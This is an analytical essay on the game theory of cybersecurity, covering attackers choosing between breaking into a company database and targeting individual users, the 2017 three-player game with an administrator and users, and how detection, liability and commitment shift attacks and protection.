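In Florêncio and Herley's example, a bank customer with $100 uses a dog's name as a password. Exploiting this looks profitable but probably isn't. Suppose that 1 percent of customers use such a password, 1 percent have a dog whose name a program can find online, and 1 percent have a bank username that a program can find. If these are independent, all three are true of one customer in a million. If 100 attackers try the same trick, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money. Each then earns an average of one ten-thousandth of a cent per customer attacked, which is unlikely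 to cover the cost of the search.

This is a form of the free riding that Varian described under total effort. Each user who resists an attack method makes it less profitable, and if it becomes unprofitable, even users who would have fallen for it are safe. Florêncio and Herley conclude that the variety of people's bad habits matters more than how bad each habit is. A weak password is most dangerous when many others use the same one, because an attacker can then try it on everybody.

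Better fraud detection helps careful and careless users alike, because a higher detection rate b reduces attackers' income from every method. Raising b from 90 to 95 percent halves that income. Florêncio and Herley suggest that a bank may gain more from improving detection than from helping customers avoid attacks.

They cite estimates that criminals hijacked fewer than 5 percent of users' accounts a year, although surveys found that most people reused passwords. These figures fit their argument, but they do not show how much of the protection came from other users' efforts rather than banks' checks. The argument also assumes that each account is a separate prize. If one careless employee's login gives access to the whole customer database, a single success may make a million failed attempts worthwhile.

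### Where a database break-in fits

In Herley's division between scalable and non-scalable attacks, a break-in is usually non-scalable if one counts companies, because each company's defences need separate work. It is scalable if one counts customers, because copying extra records takes almost no effort and each record adds to the attacker's gain.

Suppose an attempt costs $100,000 and works one time in ten, so that each success costs $1 million on average. That is 17 cents per record at a company with 6 million customers and nearly $17 at one with 60,000. Large databases also meet both of Herley's conditions for targeting: a few organisations hold a large share of all customer records, and an outsider can often tell which ones. It is hard to tell which individuals have money to steal.

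When many companies use software with the same flaw, Schechter and Smith's parallel thief can attack all of them with one capability. The cost per company falls, so smaller databases become worth attacking, and the break-in becomes scalable by either measure.

Turning stolen records into money, however, may again take effort for each victim. Herley points out that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules", who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible method. A mule is useful only once or twice before the bank starts to reverse the transfers, so the supply of mules limits what a thief can earn from even a very large file of bank logins.

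An attacker who threatens to publish the data avoids this problem, because a single payment from the company replaces millions of small thefts. The value a game assigns to the database, such as the 10 used above, should therefore reflect how the attacker plans to get paid as well as the number of records.

### Contests over many targets at once

In a Colonel Blotto game, two players simultaneously divide their fixed budgets among several battlefields. Whoever puts more into a battlefield wins its whole value. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the game to the French mathematician Émile Borel in 1921. Gross and Wagner named the colonel Blotto in 1950 and solved the game for two battlefields. In 2006, the economist Brian Roberson solved it for three or more battlefields of equal value and unequal budgets, and applications to security followed.

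Players have to randomise because any fixed division can be beaten. If each side has six units to divide among three equally valuable websites, a defender who plays 2-2-2 loses two sites to an attacker who plays 3-3-0. But 3-3-0 loses two sites to 4-1-1, and 4-1-1 loses two to 2-2-2.

Chia and Chuang (2011), in *Colonel Blotto in the Phishing War*, applied the game to phishers and the specialists who take down their fraudulent sites. The phisher can add contests by creating more sites, which stretches the specialists' resources. Chia and Chuang found that attackers with fewer resources create more sites. The best number also depends on what a new site costs and how likely the specialists are to detect it. Depending on the chance of detection, an attacker may do better to put resources into keeping the existing sites up for longer. A rise in the number of phishing sites therefore does not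 show that phishers have become stronger. (The choice here is how many sites to run, not whether to attack users or a database. Benkő, Parti and Biczók (2026), in *Cybercrime and Prevention*, have since used Colonel Blotto to study attackers who deceive employees.)

Colonel Blotto's winner-takes-all rule is crude for security, where extra effort usually changes the odds gradually. *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* (Xu and Lui, 2014) models an attacker and a defender who divide their resources among parallel targets, where the chance of breaching a target depends on how much both spend there. In one version, this chance is the strength of the attack multiplied by the share of attacks that get past the defence. The attacker maximises the value stolen minus the cost of attacking, while the defender minimises the value lost plus the cost of defence.

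If both sides have ample budgets, they treat each target separately and spend on it until the return on the last unit equals its cost. A limited budget links the targets, because anything spent on one can't be spent on another. The last unit spent must then bring the same return on every target that receives any resources.

A simplified case shows the effect on the defender. The database is worth 10, users are worth 2, protection stops every attack it meets, and each attack costs the attacker 1. The defender divides protection between the two targets:

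| | Database | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Ample protection, users worth 2 | 90% | 50% |
| Ample protection, users worth 4 | 90% | 75% |
| One unit of protection, users worth 2 | 83% | 17% |
| One unit of protection, users worth 4 | 71% | 29% |

With ample protection, a rise in the value of users' accounts leaves the database's protection unchanged. With only one unit of protection, the same rise lowers the database's protection by 12 percentage points. The attacker also spreads attacks across the database and users. With one unit of protection and users worth 2, five out of six attacks go to users, because the defender guards the database much more closely.

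Xu and Lui's defender always puts more resources into the more valuable of two defended targets. Their attacker does the same only if each extra unit of defence removes a smaller proportion of the remaining risk than the unit before. If the proportion stays constant, the attacker puts the same amount into both targets, and if it grows, the attacker avoids the more valuable one. Whether better protection for a database will drive attackers towards its users therefore depends partly on how quickly the benefit of extra spending on the database falls.

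A larger budget does not always help the attacker either. In an extended version, Xu and Lui (2022) describe an arms race that can occur when the defender has ample resources and the attacker does not. If the attacker gets more resources and uses them on the same targets, the defender responds with more protection, and both may end up worse off. The attacker may do better to look for new targets.

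In Xu and Lui's model, the Stackelberg game and the game of Bier and colleagues, one defender controls all the targets. That defender can take protection away from users to strengthen the database, but a customer who looks after only one account has no reason to accept this.

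## The 2017 game with an attacker, an administrator and a user

In 2015, Ryutov and colleagues proposed a three-way security game among attackers, defenders and users. They examined the players' motives and conflicting aims, both psychological and technical, and advised on choosing games that capture them. They thanked Heather Rosoff and Richard John for helping to develop the ideas. Rosoff and John published a playable version with Jinshu Cui in 2017.

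CPS-VO's *Understanding and Influencing Security and Privacy Decision-making*, the online record of a 2013–2016 University of Southern California project, separates the same three groups. It describes end users as people who do not intend to attack a system but are indifferent to its security.

### The rules

Cui and colleagues asked each player to act as an attacker who wants customers' financial information from an online shop. The shop has several customer databases and more than 2 million customers. In each round the attacker chooses one of three actions:

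- attack a database, which holds the records of about 800 customers
- attack a group of individual accounts through the customers' own computers, for the records of about 200 customers
- do nothing, which costs nothing and earns nothing

Iqbal and colleagues give phishing as an example of the second action, and the rules fit phishing and a break-in to a home computer equally well. In the game, attacking the database yields only four times as many records as attacking users, compared with about seventy times as many in the Odido example.

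Attacking a database takes at least two rounds. The attacker first spends a round trying to obtain a capability. If this succeeds, the attacker can attack the database in the next round, but loses the capability if it goes unused in that round. An attack on users takes one round and needs no capability. Iqbal and colleagues consider the two-step attack one of the model's more interesting features because it represents the greater technical skill needed to break into a database.

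In each round, the administrator has either standard or enhanced security. The users also have one of these two levels, which is the same for all of them. Enhanced site security protects the database and also makes users harder to attack, as an email filter does. Enhanced user security protects only the users' own accounts. The attacker learns the levels only after the round, but knows beforehand how often each combination occurred over the last 100 attack attempts.

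In Cui and colleagues' game, a computer drew the administrator's and the user's security levels from fixed probabilities, and neither defender had payoffs or reacted to attacks. The attacker therefore faced a decision under risk, like the choice between 10 and 2 in the earlier example. Cui and colleagues did not compute an equilibrium. The rules determine which target is worth more at given levels of protection, but not which levels an administrator and a user would choose.

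### What each target pays

Cui and colleagues made two versions of the game. In the first, better security lowered the attacker's chance of success, but luck also played a part. In the second, the security levels alone settle the result:

| | Users standard | Users enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the database, administrator standard | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Attack the database, administrator enhanced | −$3.00 | −$3.00 |
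| Attack users, administrator standard | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| Attack users, administrator enhanced | $0.50 | −$0.50 |

The database payoffs apply only to an attacker who already has a capability. An attacker loses six times as much from a failed attack on the database as from the worst result of an attack on users.

The payoffs from attacking users follow a simple formula:

payoff from users = 1 − 0.5d − u

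Here d is 1 if the administrator has enhanced security and 0 otherwise, and u is defined the same way for users. The administrator's enhanced security reduces an attacker's payoff by $9 for attacking the database but only $0.50 for attacking users. Users' enhanced security reduces the payoff for attacking them by $1 and has no effect on the payoff for attacking the database. In this game, an attacker can't get into the database through a careless user, though real attackers sometimes do.

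The same formula gives the average payoff if d and u stand for the share of rounds with enhanced security. With both at 50 percent, an attack on users is worth an average of 1 − 0.25 − 0.5 = $0.25, and the second step of a database attack is worth an average of 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 3 = $1.50.

These averages are the same whether the two defences are complementing, substituting or independent, because the database payoff depends only on the administrator and the two defences reduce the payoff from users by separate amounts. The relationship between the defences does affect the risk of attacking users. In the second version, complementing defences have the same level in 90 rounds out of 100, and substituting defences have opposite levels in 90 out of 100.

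| Attack on users | Complementing | Independent | Substituting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Standard deviation | $0.72 | $0.56 | $0.34 |
| Chance of losing money | 45% | 25% | 5% |

An attacker loses money on users only when both defences are enhanced, which seldom happens if the defences are substituting. A risk-averse attacker should therefore find users most attractive under substituting defences. In parts of the experiments, however, people more often chose not to attack under substituting defences than under independent ones.

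### The value of a two-step attack

The $1.50 overstates what the database is worth, because it leaves out the rounds and the money that the attacker spends on getting a capability. Let p be the chance that a try produces a capability, c the cost of a try, and R the expected payoff of the second step. Each try takes one round and costs c. With probability p, a second round follows, worth R on average. A try therefore brings in pR − c and takes up 1 + p rounds, so over a long game

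value per round = (pR − c) / (1 + p)

The values of p and c can be inferred from other figures in the paper. Cui and colleagues report that a database attack lasts about three rounds on average, which fits a p of 0.5, since an attacker would then need two tries on average before the attack itself. In actual play, 2,978 of 5,861 tries (51 percent) produced a capability, which also fits. They value the database at about $0.33 per round when the administrator has enhanced security half the time. With p at 0.5 and R at $1.50, the formula gives that figure if a try costs $0.25 on average.

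Over 300 rounds, an attacker who keeps trying for the database makes about 200 attempts, which cost a total of $50. These produce 100 capabilities and so 100 attacks, which earn a total of $150. The profit is $100, or $0.33 a round.

The same method works for the first version, where the inferred cost of a try is $0.50:

| Average payoff, both defenders enhanced half the time | First version | Second version |
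|---|---|---|
| Second step of a database attack | $4.50 | $1.50 |
| Database, per round | $1.17 | $0.33 |
| Users, per round | $0.50 | $0.25 |

In both versions, an attacker who wants the highest average payoff should attack the database. The exception is an attacker without a capability in the last round, who should attack users because a new capability would be useless by then. But the database's advantage is much smaller than it looks from the second step alone. In the second version it shrinks from $1.25 to about 8 cents a round, so a small change in security can reverse the choice.

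### When the attacker changes target

Suppose users have enhanced security half the time and the administrator's share varies. The attacker's averages per round are then:

| Administrator enhanced | Database, if one step were enough | Database, two steps | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $2.40 | $0.63 | $0.30 |
| 50% | $1.50 | $0.33 | $0.25 |
| 53.3% | $1.20 | $0.23 | $0.23 |
| 60% | $0.60 | $0.03 | $0.20 |
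| 64.7% | $0.18 | −$0.11 | $0.18 |

If a database attack took only one step, the attacker would switch to users once the administrator enhanced security about 65 percent of the time. With two steps, the attacker switches at 53 percent, so the need for a capability means the administrator doesn't have to enhance security as often to deter attacks on the database.

Both thresholds matter in the two-step game because they apply to different attackers. An attacker without a capability should stop looking for one once the share reaches 53 percent. An attacker who already has a capability no longer has to obtain it, and should use it as long as the second step is worth more than a round spent on users, which is true up to 65 percent. An administrator who raises the share from 50 to 60 percent therefore discourages new searches but does not stop attackers who already have a capability. If a working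 method leaks to every criminal, the 65 percent threshold applies to all of them.

The administrator can also bring about the switch by lowering the chance of a capability or raising the cost of a try. At 50 percent enhanced security, the database is worth no more to the attacker than users are if the chance falls from 50 to 40 percent, or if the cost rises from $0.25 to about $0.38. Cui and colleagues kept the chance fixed but note that in reality it might depend on the administrator's security. If so, the calculation understates the effect of enhanced security.

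How careful the users are also affects the choice. The next table gives the target with the highest average and its value per round:

| | Users enhanced 10% | Users enhanced 50% | Users enhanced 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator enhanced 10% | Database, $1.53 | Database, $1.53 | Database, $1.53 |
| Administrator enhanced 50% | Users, $0.65 | Database, $0.33 | Database, $0.33 |
| Administrator enhanced 90% | Users, $0.45 | Users, $0.05 | No attack, $0.00 |

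When the administrator's security is at 50 percent, raising users' security from 10 to 50 percent makes the attacker switch from the users to the database. Raising it further to 90 percent doesn't change the attacker's income, because the attacker is no longer targeting users. This kind of threat shifting worries database owners, and it can happen even when the administrator changes nothing.

Deterring the attacker requires enhanced security from both the administrator and the users. The administrator has to use it at least 61 percent of the time to make the search for a capability unprofitable. At that level, users need to use it about 69 percent of the time to make attacks on them unprofitable too. Even if the administrator always uses it, users still need to use it half the time. Site security alone doesn't deter the attacker when users are careless, because enhanced site security reduces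 a $1 prize by only $0.50.

These results rest on payoffs that the researchers chose for an experiment, not on estimates from real crimes. If the prize were $60 instead of $6 and nothing else changed, the attacker would prefer the database until the administrator used enhanced security about 94 percent of the time. The 53 percent figure therefore doesn't show how much protection a real company needs. The effect behind it, that preparation makes an attacker more willing to choose the easier target, does not depend on the exact payoffs.

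### Delay and cost

Preparation takes time and costs money, and the two affect attackers differently. The following table shows the one-step attack with each added separately. In "Delay only", tries take time but are free. In "Cost only", the attacker pays for two tries but gets the capability immediately.

| | Database per round, both defenders enhanced half the time | Administrator's share at which the attacker switches to users |
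|---|---|---|
| One step | $1.50 | 65% |
| Delay only | $0.50 | 60% |
| Cost only | $1.00 | 59% |
| Delay and cost | $0.33 | 53% |

At 50 percent, delay reduces the database's value more than cost does, because it spreads a payoff of $1.50 over three rounds. Near the point where the attacker switches, the payoff is smaller, so delay reduces it by less, while two tries cost $0.50 at any level of security. Delay and cost therefore have about equal effects on where the attacker switches.

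Delay matters only because the attacker could have used the time for something else. A database attack takes three rounds, in each of which the attacker could have earned $0.25 by attacking users. The attack therefore costs $1.25, made up of $0.50 for the tries and $0.75 in lost income. The second step is worth $1.50, which leaves $0.25 over three rounds, the same gain of about 8 cents a round as before.

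A spy who wants only this database gives up no income from users by attacking it. The attack is worthwhile for the spy as long as the second step is worth more than the $0.50 spent on tries, which is true until the administrator uses enhanced security 61 percent of the time. If a new defence made each try take two rounds instead of one, at the same cost, a database attack would take five rounds on average and earn $0.20 a round. A thief after money would then switch to users, while the spy would continue attacking the database more slowly.

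The rules also force the attacker to do one thing at a time. A gang may be able to search for a way into the database with automated tools while it sends phishing emails. Its search then displaces no other income, and only the round of the attack itself does. The gang keeps trying for the database until the administrator reaches 59 percent, as in the row for cost alone. Slowing down an attacker is thus a good defence against people who have to choose how to spend their time, and a weaker one against those who can search in the background. (Delay can still hurt a patient attacker if each extra week adds to the risk of arrest, but the game has no such risk.)

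### A capability that lasts

In the game, a capability works once and expires after one round, whereas Schechter and Smith's serial thief uses the same flaw until someone repairs it. A capability could instead work for n attacks on average, each on a different one of the shop's databases and each facing a fresh draw of the administrator's security. With two tries per capability, the attacker would then spend n + 2 rounds and earn n × $1.50 − $0.50. Income per round would rise from $0.33 for one use to $0.63 for two and $1.21 for ten. With more uses, the extra step protects the database less, and the attacker's income per round approaches the $1.50 of a one-step attack.

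*The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* assumes that attackers avoid unnecessary effort, and hypothesises that each has only one reliable method of attack for a given version of a program. If this is right, blocking that method may be enough to stop mass attackers, even where the company cannot update the whole system. Such attackers would also lose a great deal when they lose a capability, as they do in the 2017 game, while an attacker with several methods in reserve would lose much less.

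A lasting capability is worth even more to an attacker who can see the administrator's security level before attacking. That attacker can wait for a round with standard security and collect $6 every time. If the administrator uses enhanced security half the time, getting the capability takes two rounds on average, and waiting for standard security and attacking takes another two. The profit is $5.50 over four rounds, or about $1.38 a round, about four times the $0.33 in the original game.

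### Detection between the two steps

A two-step attack gives the administrator a chance to find the intruder between the steps. The game does not model detection explicitly, and every unused capability lasts exactly one round. One could add detection by assuming that the administrator discovers a share of capabilities before the attacker uses them.

The effect depends on what the administrator does next. If the administrator repairs the flaw and the attacker notices, the attacker loses the capability but can spend the round on something else. If the attacker does not notice, the attack fails and wastes a round. The administrator can also leave the way in apparently open and catch the attacker in the act, at the usual penalty of $3. With both defenders enhanced half the time, these are the shares of capabilities that the administrator has to detect:

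| Response to a detected capability | Attacker switches to users | Database no longer pays at all |
|---|---|---|
| Repair that the attacker notices | 20% | 67% |
| Repair that the attacker does not notice | 17% | 67% |
| Trap | 6% | 22% |

Moderate detection is enough to make the attacker switch targets. A trap requires much less detection than a repair because it turns an attack worth $1.50 on average into a certain loss of $3, while a repair only removes the gain. In practice, however, a trap is riskier for the company, since an administrator who misjudges the intruder's access may lose the data while waiting.

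Iqbal and colleagues describe another reason not to remove an intruder at once. In a 2017 model by Horák and colleagues, an attacker whom the defender removes immediately learns something about how the defender detects intruders and can come back undetected. The defender may do better to let the attacker stay for a time and feed them useless data.

#### A race to find the flaw

Detection can also come before the attacker has obtained a capability, if the administrator finds the flaw first. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models this as a race. The defender first commits to a level of testing and incident response. The attacker sees this commitment, decides how much to spend on searching, and pays in advance. If the defender finds the flaw first, the opportunity ends. If the attacker finds it first, the attacker gains at a certain rate until the defender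 closes the way in.

An invented example shows how the two kinds of defence work. An attacker would need 30 days on average to find a flaw, and an administrator would need 10. If both search at a constant rate, the attacker finds it first one time in four. A successful attacker earns $10,000 a day for the 20 days the administrator takes to respond, or $200,000, so the search has an expected return of $50,000 and is profitable if it costs $40,000. The administrator can make it unprofitable in either of two ways. Testing twice as fast reduces the attacker's chance of finding the flaw first to one in seven, and the expected return to about $29,000. Halving the response time to 10 days instead reduces the expected return to $25,000.

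Faster response is less useful against data theft. The example assumes that the attacker earns a steady income from access, as someone who reads a company's messages might. A thief who copies the whole database on the first day already has most of the gain, so responding after 10 days instead of 20 takes away little of it. Faster testing still helps, because it prevents the theft.

#### How much time there is

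Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, used a public collection of incident reports up to 2016 to study how quickly companies discover attacks. They found 150 cases of hacking or malicious software with an exact discovery time. Discovery took 198 days on average, and victims discovered about a third of the attacks within 60 days.

The relevant time is the gap between getting in and taking the data. An exact figure is available for only five cases, ranging from two days to two months. In the four of these that also had an exact discovery time, the thief took the data before the victim noticed anything. In one case, the thief took the data seven days after getting in, and the victim discovered the breach three days later.

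This suggests that companies often fail to detect an intruder between the steps, but it can't show how often. When an administrator closes a way in before anything happens, there is usually no breach to report, so such a collection leaves out most of these successes. The cases are also few and about a decade old. The thresholds of 6 to 20 percent depend on the share of capabilities that administrators detect in time, and that share remains unknown.

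Farhang and Grossklags also built a model in which attacker and defender both act at regular intervals. The defender checks the system for intruders, but a check reveals only attacks that have already succeeded. If the checks are frequent enough, the share of time during which the defender controls the system is

share = (A − C/2 − D − R) / A

where A is the time between attacks, C the time between checks, D the time that detection takes and R the time needed to restore the system. With attacks every 100 days, checks every 20 days, and 5 days each for detection and restoration, the defender is in control 80 percent of the time. The time that the attacker needs to break in does not appear in the formula. An attacker who takes 30 days instead of 10 finishes later, but then waits just as long on average for the next check, and holds the system just as long.

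In this model, slowing the attacker down therefore does not help as long as checks remain frequent enough, and the money would be better spent on faster detection and repair. Slowing the attacker does help between the steps of the 2017 game, because a slower attacker earns less and might leave for another target. The results differ because Farhang and Grossklags fix the time between attacks and do not let the defender catch an attack in progress. The share of time in control is also a poor measure of the loss for a customer database, where a single hour of access may be enough.

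#### What the attacker keeps

When a capability expires in the 2017 game, the attacker starts again with the same chance as before. In reality, the attacker may remember how the network is organised or still have some of the passwords. *FlipLeakage*, by Farhang and Grossklags, lets the attacker keep a random share of control, from none to all of it, when the defender resets the system. In that model, the attacker also gains some information before the attack is complete, and no reset can recover it.

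The defender in this model can't see attacks, so it has to reset the system on a schedule, for instance by changing passwords or reinstalling software. The attacker can see the resets and starts again right after each one. In one of the paper's numerical examples, if the unit of time is a month, an attack takes 3.3 months on average. Costs are measured as fractions of the value of fully controlling the system for a month. The best schedule is a reset every 26 days if each reset costs 0.2, and every 44 days if each costs 0.4. At a cost of 0.7, no schedule is worthwhile, so the defender stops resetting. The attacker gives up if an attack costs more than the attacker can gain from it before the next reset.

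A reset protects a database best if it both closes the way in and makes the attacker's knowledge useless. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), for example, defences can change a system's configuration so that what the attacker has learned no longer applies. The attacker then has to pay for the first step again. The same holds for longer chains of attack, such as the one in a later game from CREATE, the research centre behind the 2017 game, where an attacker has to get through three levels of a system.

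## The equilibrium when administrator and user defend separately

Cui and colleagues let a computer set the defenders' security levels, so their 2017 paper contains no equilibrium. Finding one requires giving the administrator and the users costs and losses of their own. The solution below is a new calculation that combines the attacker's payoffs from the second version of the game with invented figures for the defenders.

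### Solving the three-player game

Each defender chooses how often to use enhanced security and picks the rounds at random. Neither sees the attacker's first step, the search for a capability, and neither adjusts to what happened in earlier rounds. An administrator who knew that someone had just obtained a capability would use enhanced security in the next round, and the attacker would lose $3 on every attack on the database.

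An attacker who sometimes attacks the database, sometimes attacks users and sometimes does nothing must expect the same from all three. Doing nothing is worth zero, so the other two must be worth zero as well. If the administrator uses enhanced security in a share d of rounds and users in a share u, the two-step formula and the formula for users give

database: (0.5 × (6 − 9d) − 0.25) / 1.5 = 0, so d = 0.61

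users: 1 − 0.5d − u = 0, so u = 0.69

The defenders' costs determine how often the attacker strikes. Suppose that enhanced security costs the administrator 1 a round and saves 10 whenever an attack on the database comes. The administrator is indifferent between the two levels if

10 × database attacks per round = 1

which means 0.1 attacks a round. If enhanced security costs users 0.2 a round and saves them 1 per attack on users, they are indifferent at 0.2 attacks a round. A completed database attack takes three rounds on average, so database attacks fill 30 percent of the attacker's time and attacks on users another 20 percent. In the remaining half of the rounds, the attacker does nothing.

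Over 100 rounds, this attacker tries 20 times to get a capability, attacks the database 10 times and attacks users 20 times. About four of the database attacks succeed, because the administrator has standard security 39 percent of the time.

With these figures, the game has no other equilibrium in fixed shares. If the administrator always used enhanced security, nobody would attack the database and the expense would be pointless. If the administrator never used it, someone would attack the database every third round, and enhanced security would save more than three times its cost.

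Arce (2026), in *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities*, interprets a large population's mixed strategy as the proportion of people who choose each action. On that reading, 69 percent of users always have enhanced security and the rest never do, so individuals need not change settings at random.

### What changes when someone else pays

Many proposals for better security would change who bears its costs. For example, a law might require companies to compensate customers whose accounts are attacked. According to *Regulating Data Privacy and Cybersecurity* (2023), firms in the UK that fail to ensure adequate security may have to reimburse consumers or pay fines, and these rules determine how firms and consumers share the damage.

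Suppose that liability of this kind means enhanced site security also saves the administrator 1 for every attack on users. The administrator is then indifferent when 10 × database attacks + 1 × 0.2 = 1, so database attacks fall from 0.1 to 0.08 a round. The next table compares this with other changes, each made separately:

| | Administrator enhanced | Users enhanced | Database attacks per 100 rounds | Attacks on users per 100 rounds | Rounds without attack activity |
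|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 61% | 69% | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Company liable for attacks on users | 61% | 69% | 8 | 20 | 56 |
| Users' security costs half as much | 61% | 69% | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Penalty for a failed database attack doubled to $6 | 46% | 77% | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Users' security costs four times as much | 33% | 0% | 10 | 70 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, the new division of costs changes the frequency of attacks but not the level of protection. Liability gives the administrator another reason to use enhanced security. If database attacks stayed at 10, the administrator would always use it, and attackers would then stop attacking the database. Database attacks must therefore fall until the administrator is again indifferent. Although the liability is for attacks on users, only attacks on the database fall, because the number of attacks on users depends on the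 users' own costs.

A heavier penalty for attackers changes protection but not attack rates, as in Fultz and Grossklags' game. The administrator can reduce enhanced site security to 46 percent of rounds, so more database attacks succeed (5.4 per 100 rounds instead of 3.9). Users have to protect themselves more because they get less protection from enhanced site security.

The pattern breaks down in the last row. Enhanced security is worth its cost to users only if they face at least 80 attacks per 100 rounds. The attacker attacks in every round but targets the database in 30 of them, which leaves only 70 for users. Users therefore stop protecting themselves. The administrator now needs only enough security to make the database no better a target than unprotected users, which takes 33 percent.

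Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, describe the same pattern for a single defender, whose payoffs affect the attacker's equilibrium strategy but not the defender's own. An attacker who can't see the defences therefore has to know what the defender stands to gain and lose, and they consider this much harder to justify in practice than assuming that the attacker observes the defences. Criminals who know nothing of a company's liability might still approach the equilibrium attack rates by trial and error, or might keep overshooting them. This makes the precise fall from 10 attacks to 8 the least reliable part of the result.

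### How one side's protection moves the attack

If attackers can see the levels of protection, a small improvement by one defender can send every attack to the other. In the following sequence, both defenders start at 50 percent, and whichever one is under attack then raises its protection:

| Change | Database, per round | Users, per round | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 50% | $0.33 | $0.25 | Database |
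| Administrator to 55% | $0.18 | $0.23 | Users |
| Users to 60% | $0.18 | $0.13 | Database |
| Administrator to 58% | $0.09 | $0.11 | Users |
| Users to 65% | $0.09 | $0.06 | Database |
| Administrator to 62% | −$0.03 | $0.04 | Users |
| Users to 70% | −$0.03 | −$0.01 | No attack |

When the administrator adds the first five points of protection, users go from facing no attacks to facing one in every round. The extra protection also makes each attack on users slightly less profitable, but this benefit is small compared with the harm from the attacks it diverts to them.

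The race ends just above 61 and 69 percent, where attacking either target is unprofitable. Both defenders may then question paying for protection against attacks that have stopped. If they reduce their protection and the attacker doesn't notice at once, the attacks return after a delay.

### Committing to protection first

Announced and believable levels of protection can stop the attacks entirely. Full deterrence requires

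d ≥ 0.61 and u ≥ 1 − d/2

so the cheapest combination in the example is a hair above the equilibrium levels. Suppose that enhanced security prevents the whole loss from an attack. In the simultaneous game, the administrator spends 0.61 a round on security and loses another 0.39 to successful database attacks, a total of 1. With commitment, the administrator spends practically the same 0.61 and loses nothing. Users save less. Their total falls from 0.20 to 0.14.

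Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in a broad class of games with one defender, the best strategy to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move at once. A defender who doesn't know whether attackers are watching can therefore use the same strategy in either case. The proof requires that a defender who can protect a group of targets can also protect any part of that group, and the result can fail when an attacker hits several targets at once. The theorem doesn't settle the 2017 game, because enhanced site security covers the database and the users only together and there is a second defender, but the calculation leads to the same conclusion.

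#### Site protection or user protection

Once the administrator has reached 61 percent, more site protection serves only to deter attacks on users. Each extra percentage point lets users reduce their own protection by half a point, so it benefits the administrator and users together only if a point of site protection costs less than half as much as a point of user protection.

In the example, enhanced site security costs five times as much as enhanced user security, so the administrator should use it only 61 percent of the time. If it cost 0.05 a round instead of 1, the best combination would be enhanced site security all the time and enhanced user security half the time. That would cost 0.15 a round, against 0.17 for using site security 61 percent of the time and user security 69 percent.

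The cost of user protection has to include the cost to every user. If stricter logins cause each of 2 million customers 10 cents' worth of trouble a month, the total is $200,000 a month. Running enhanced site security all the time would then be the cheaper way to deter attacks on users if its full monthly cost were below $100,000. A company that counts only its own expenses would never make this comparison, because it would pay for the extra security while its customers would be spared the trouble.

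A single defender who can vary several kinds of protection can deter attackers more cheaply than one who can vary only one. In a numerical example in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, deterrence costs 3.40 when the defender can buy only faster discovery of flaws, and 2.58 when they can also buy faster response.

#### Users who cannot commit together

The game treats users as one player, but the 2 million customers decide separately. If attackers stay away because 70 percent of customers have enhanced security, any one customer can drop it without changing the attackers' plans. When enough customers do so, attacks on users become profitable again. If only the administrator can commit, and commits to just above 61 percent, attacks on the database stop, but the users and the attacker return to their equilibrium of 20 attacks on users per 100 rounds.

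The company can solve this problem by requiring enhanced security on enough accounts, which in effect makes the commitment for the users. But it may lose customers who dislike the extra steps.

Commitment also makes liability matter for the level of protection. Suppose users never use enhanced security. An administrator who cares only about the database needs to use enhanced site security in just over 33 percent of rounds to send every attack to the users. If the law made the company pay enough that enhanced site security saved it 2 per attack on users, the administrator would use it in every round, because it would cost 1 and save 2. Liability would therefore roughly triple site protection, whereas in the simultaneous game it changed only the attack rates. To predict the effect of liability, a regulator needs to know whether attackers observe the defences and whether users react to attacks.

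### Complementing and substituting defences

In the 2017 game, the two defences reduce the attacker's payoff separately, so the equilibrium is the same whether they are complementing, independent or substituting. If the defences interact, the equilibrium depends on which of these they are.

Suppose that an attack on users succeeds only if both defences are standard. A phishing message might have to get past the company's email filter and then fool the customer. In another case, either weakness might be enough, for instance if a thief could get into an account with a stolen password or by tricking the company's help desk. With both defenders at enhanced security half the time and the correlations from the second version, the attack succeeds this often:

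| Attack succeeds if | Complementing | Independent | Substituting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defences are standard | 45% | 25% | 5% |
| At least one defence is standard | 55% | 75% | 95% |

When one strong defence is enough, the administrator and the users should take turns being strong. This is the worst arrangement when a single gap lets the attacker in. They should then be strong at the same times and accept being weak together.

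The effect can determine whether an attack takes place. If a phisher gains $1 when both defences are standard and loses $0.50 otherwise, the average payoff is $0.18 under complementing defences, −$0.13 under independent ones and −$0.43 under substituting ones. An attacker who can only phish would therefore attack under complementing defences and give up in the other two cases, although both defenders spend the same in all three.

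Defenders who do not talk to each other can't take turns. Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders*, assume that one defender's protection is enough to stop an attack and that the defenders randomise independently. For two defenders, the probability that a target has protection is then

1 − (1 − d) × (1 − u)

Two defenders who each independently cover a target half the time protect it 75 percent of the time, because they sometimes both cover it and sometimes both leave it open. By alternating, they could protect it all the time without either of them covering it more often. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) likewise notes that defenders who don't cooperate may be unable to achieve the best joint coverage.

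A company could alternate account by account, since it can see which customers have turned on a second login step and could apply its strictest checks to those who have not.

Interaction also changes the equilibrium. With the phisher's payoffs just given, attacks on users break even when one in three succeeds. The administrator still uses enhanced security 61 percent of the time to protect the database, so users now need it only 14 percent of the time. But their own protection helps only in the 39 percent of rounds when the site has standard security, so it becomes worthwhile at about 51 attacks per 100 rounds instead of 20. Users rely on the administrator, much as in Varian's best-shot case, and attackers try more often.

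### Defenders with separate targets

Most published work on separate defenders concerns organisations that protect similar targets, such as the operators of connected power grids. The attacker in these models usually sees all the defences and then picks one target.

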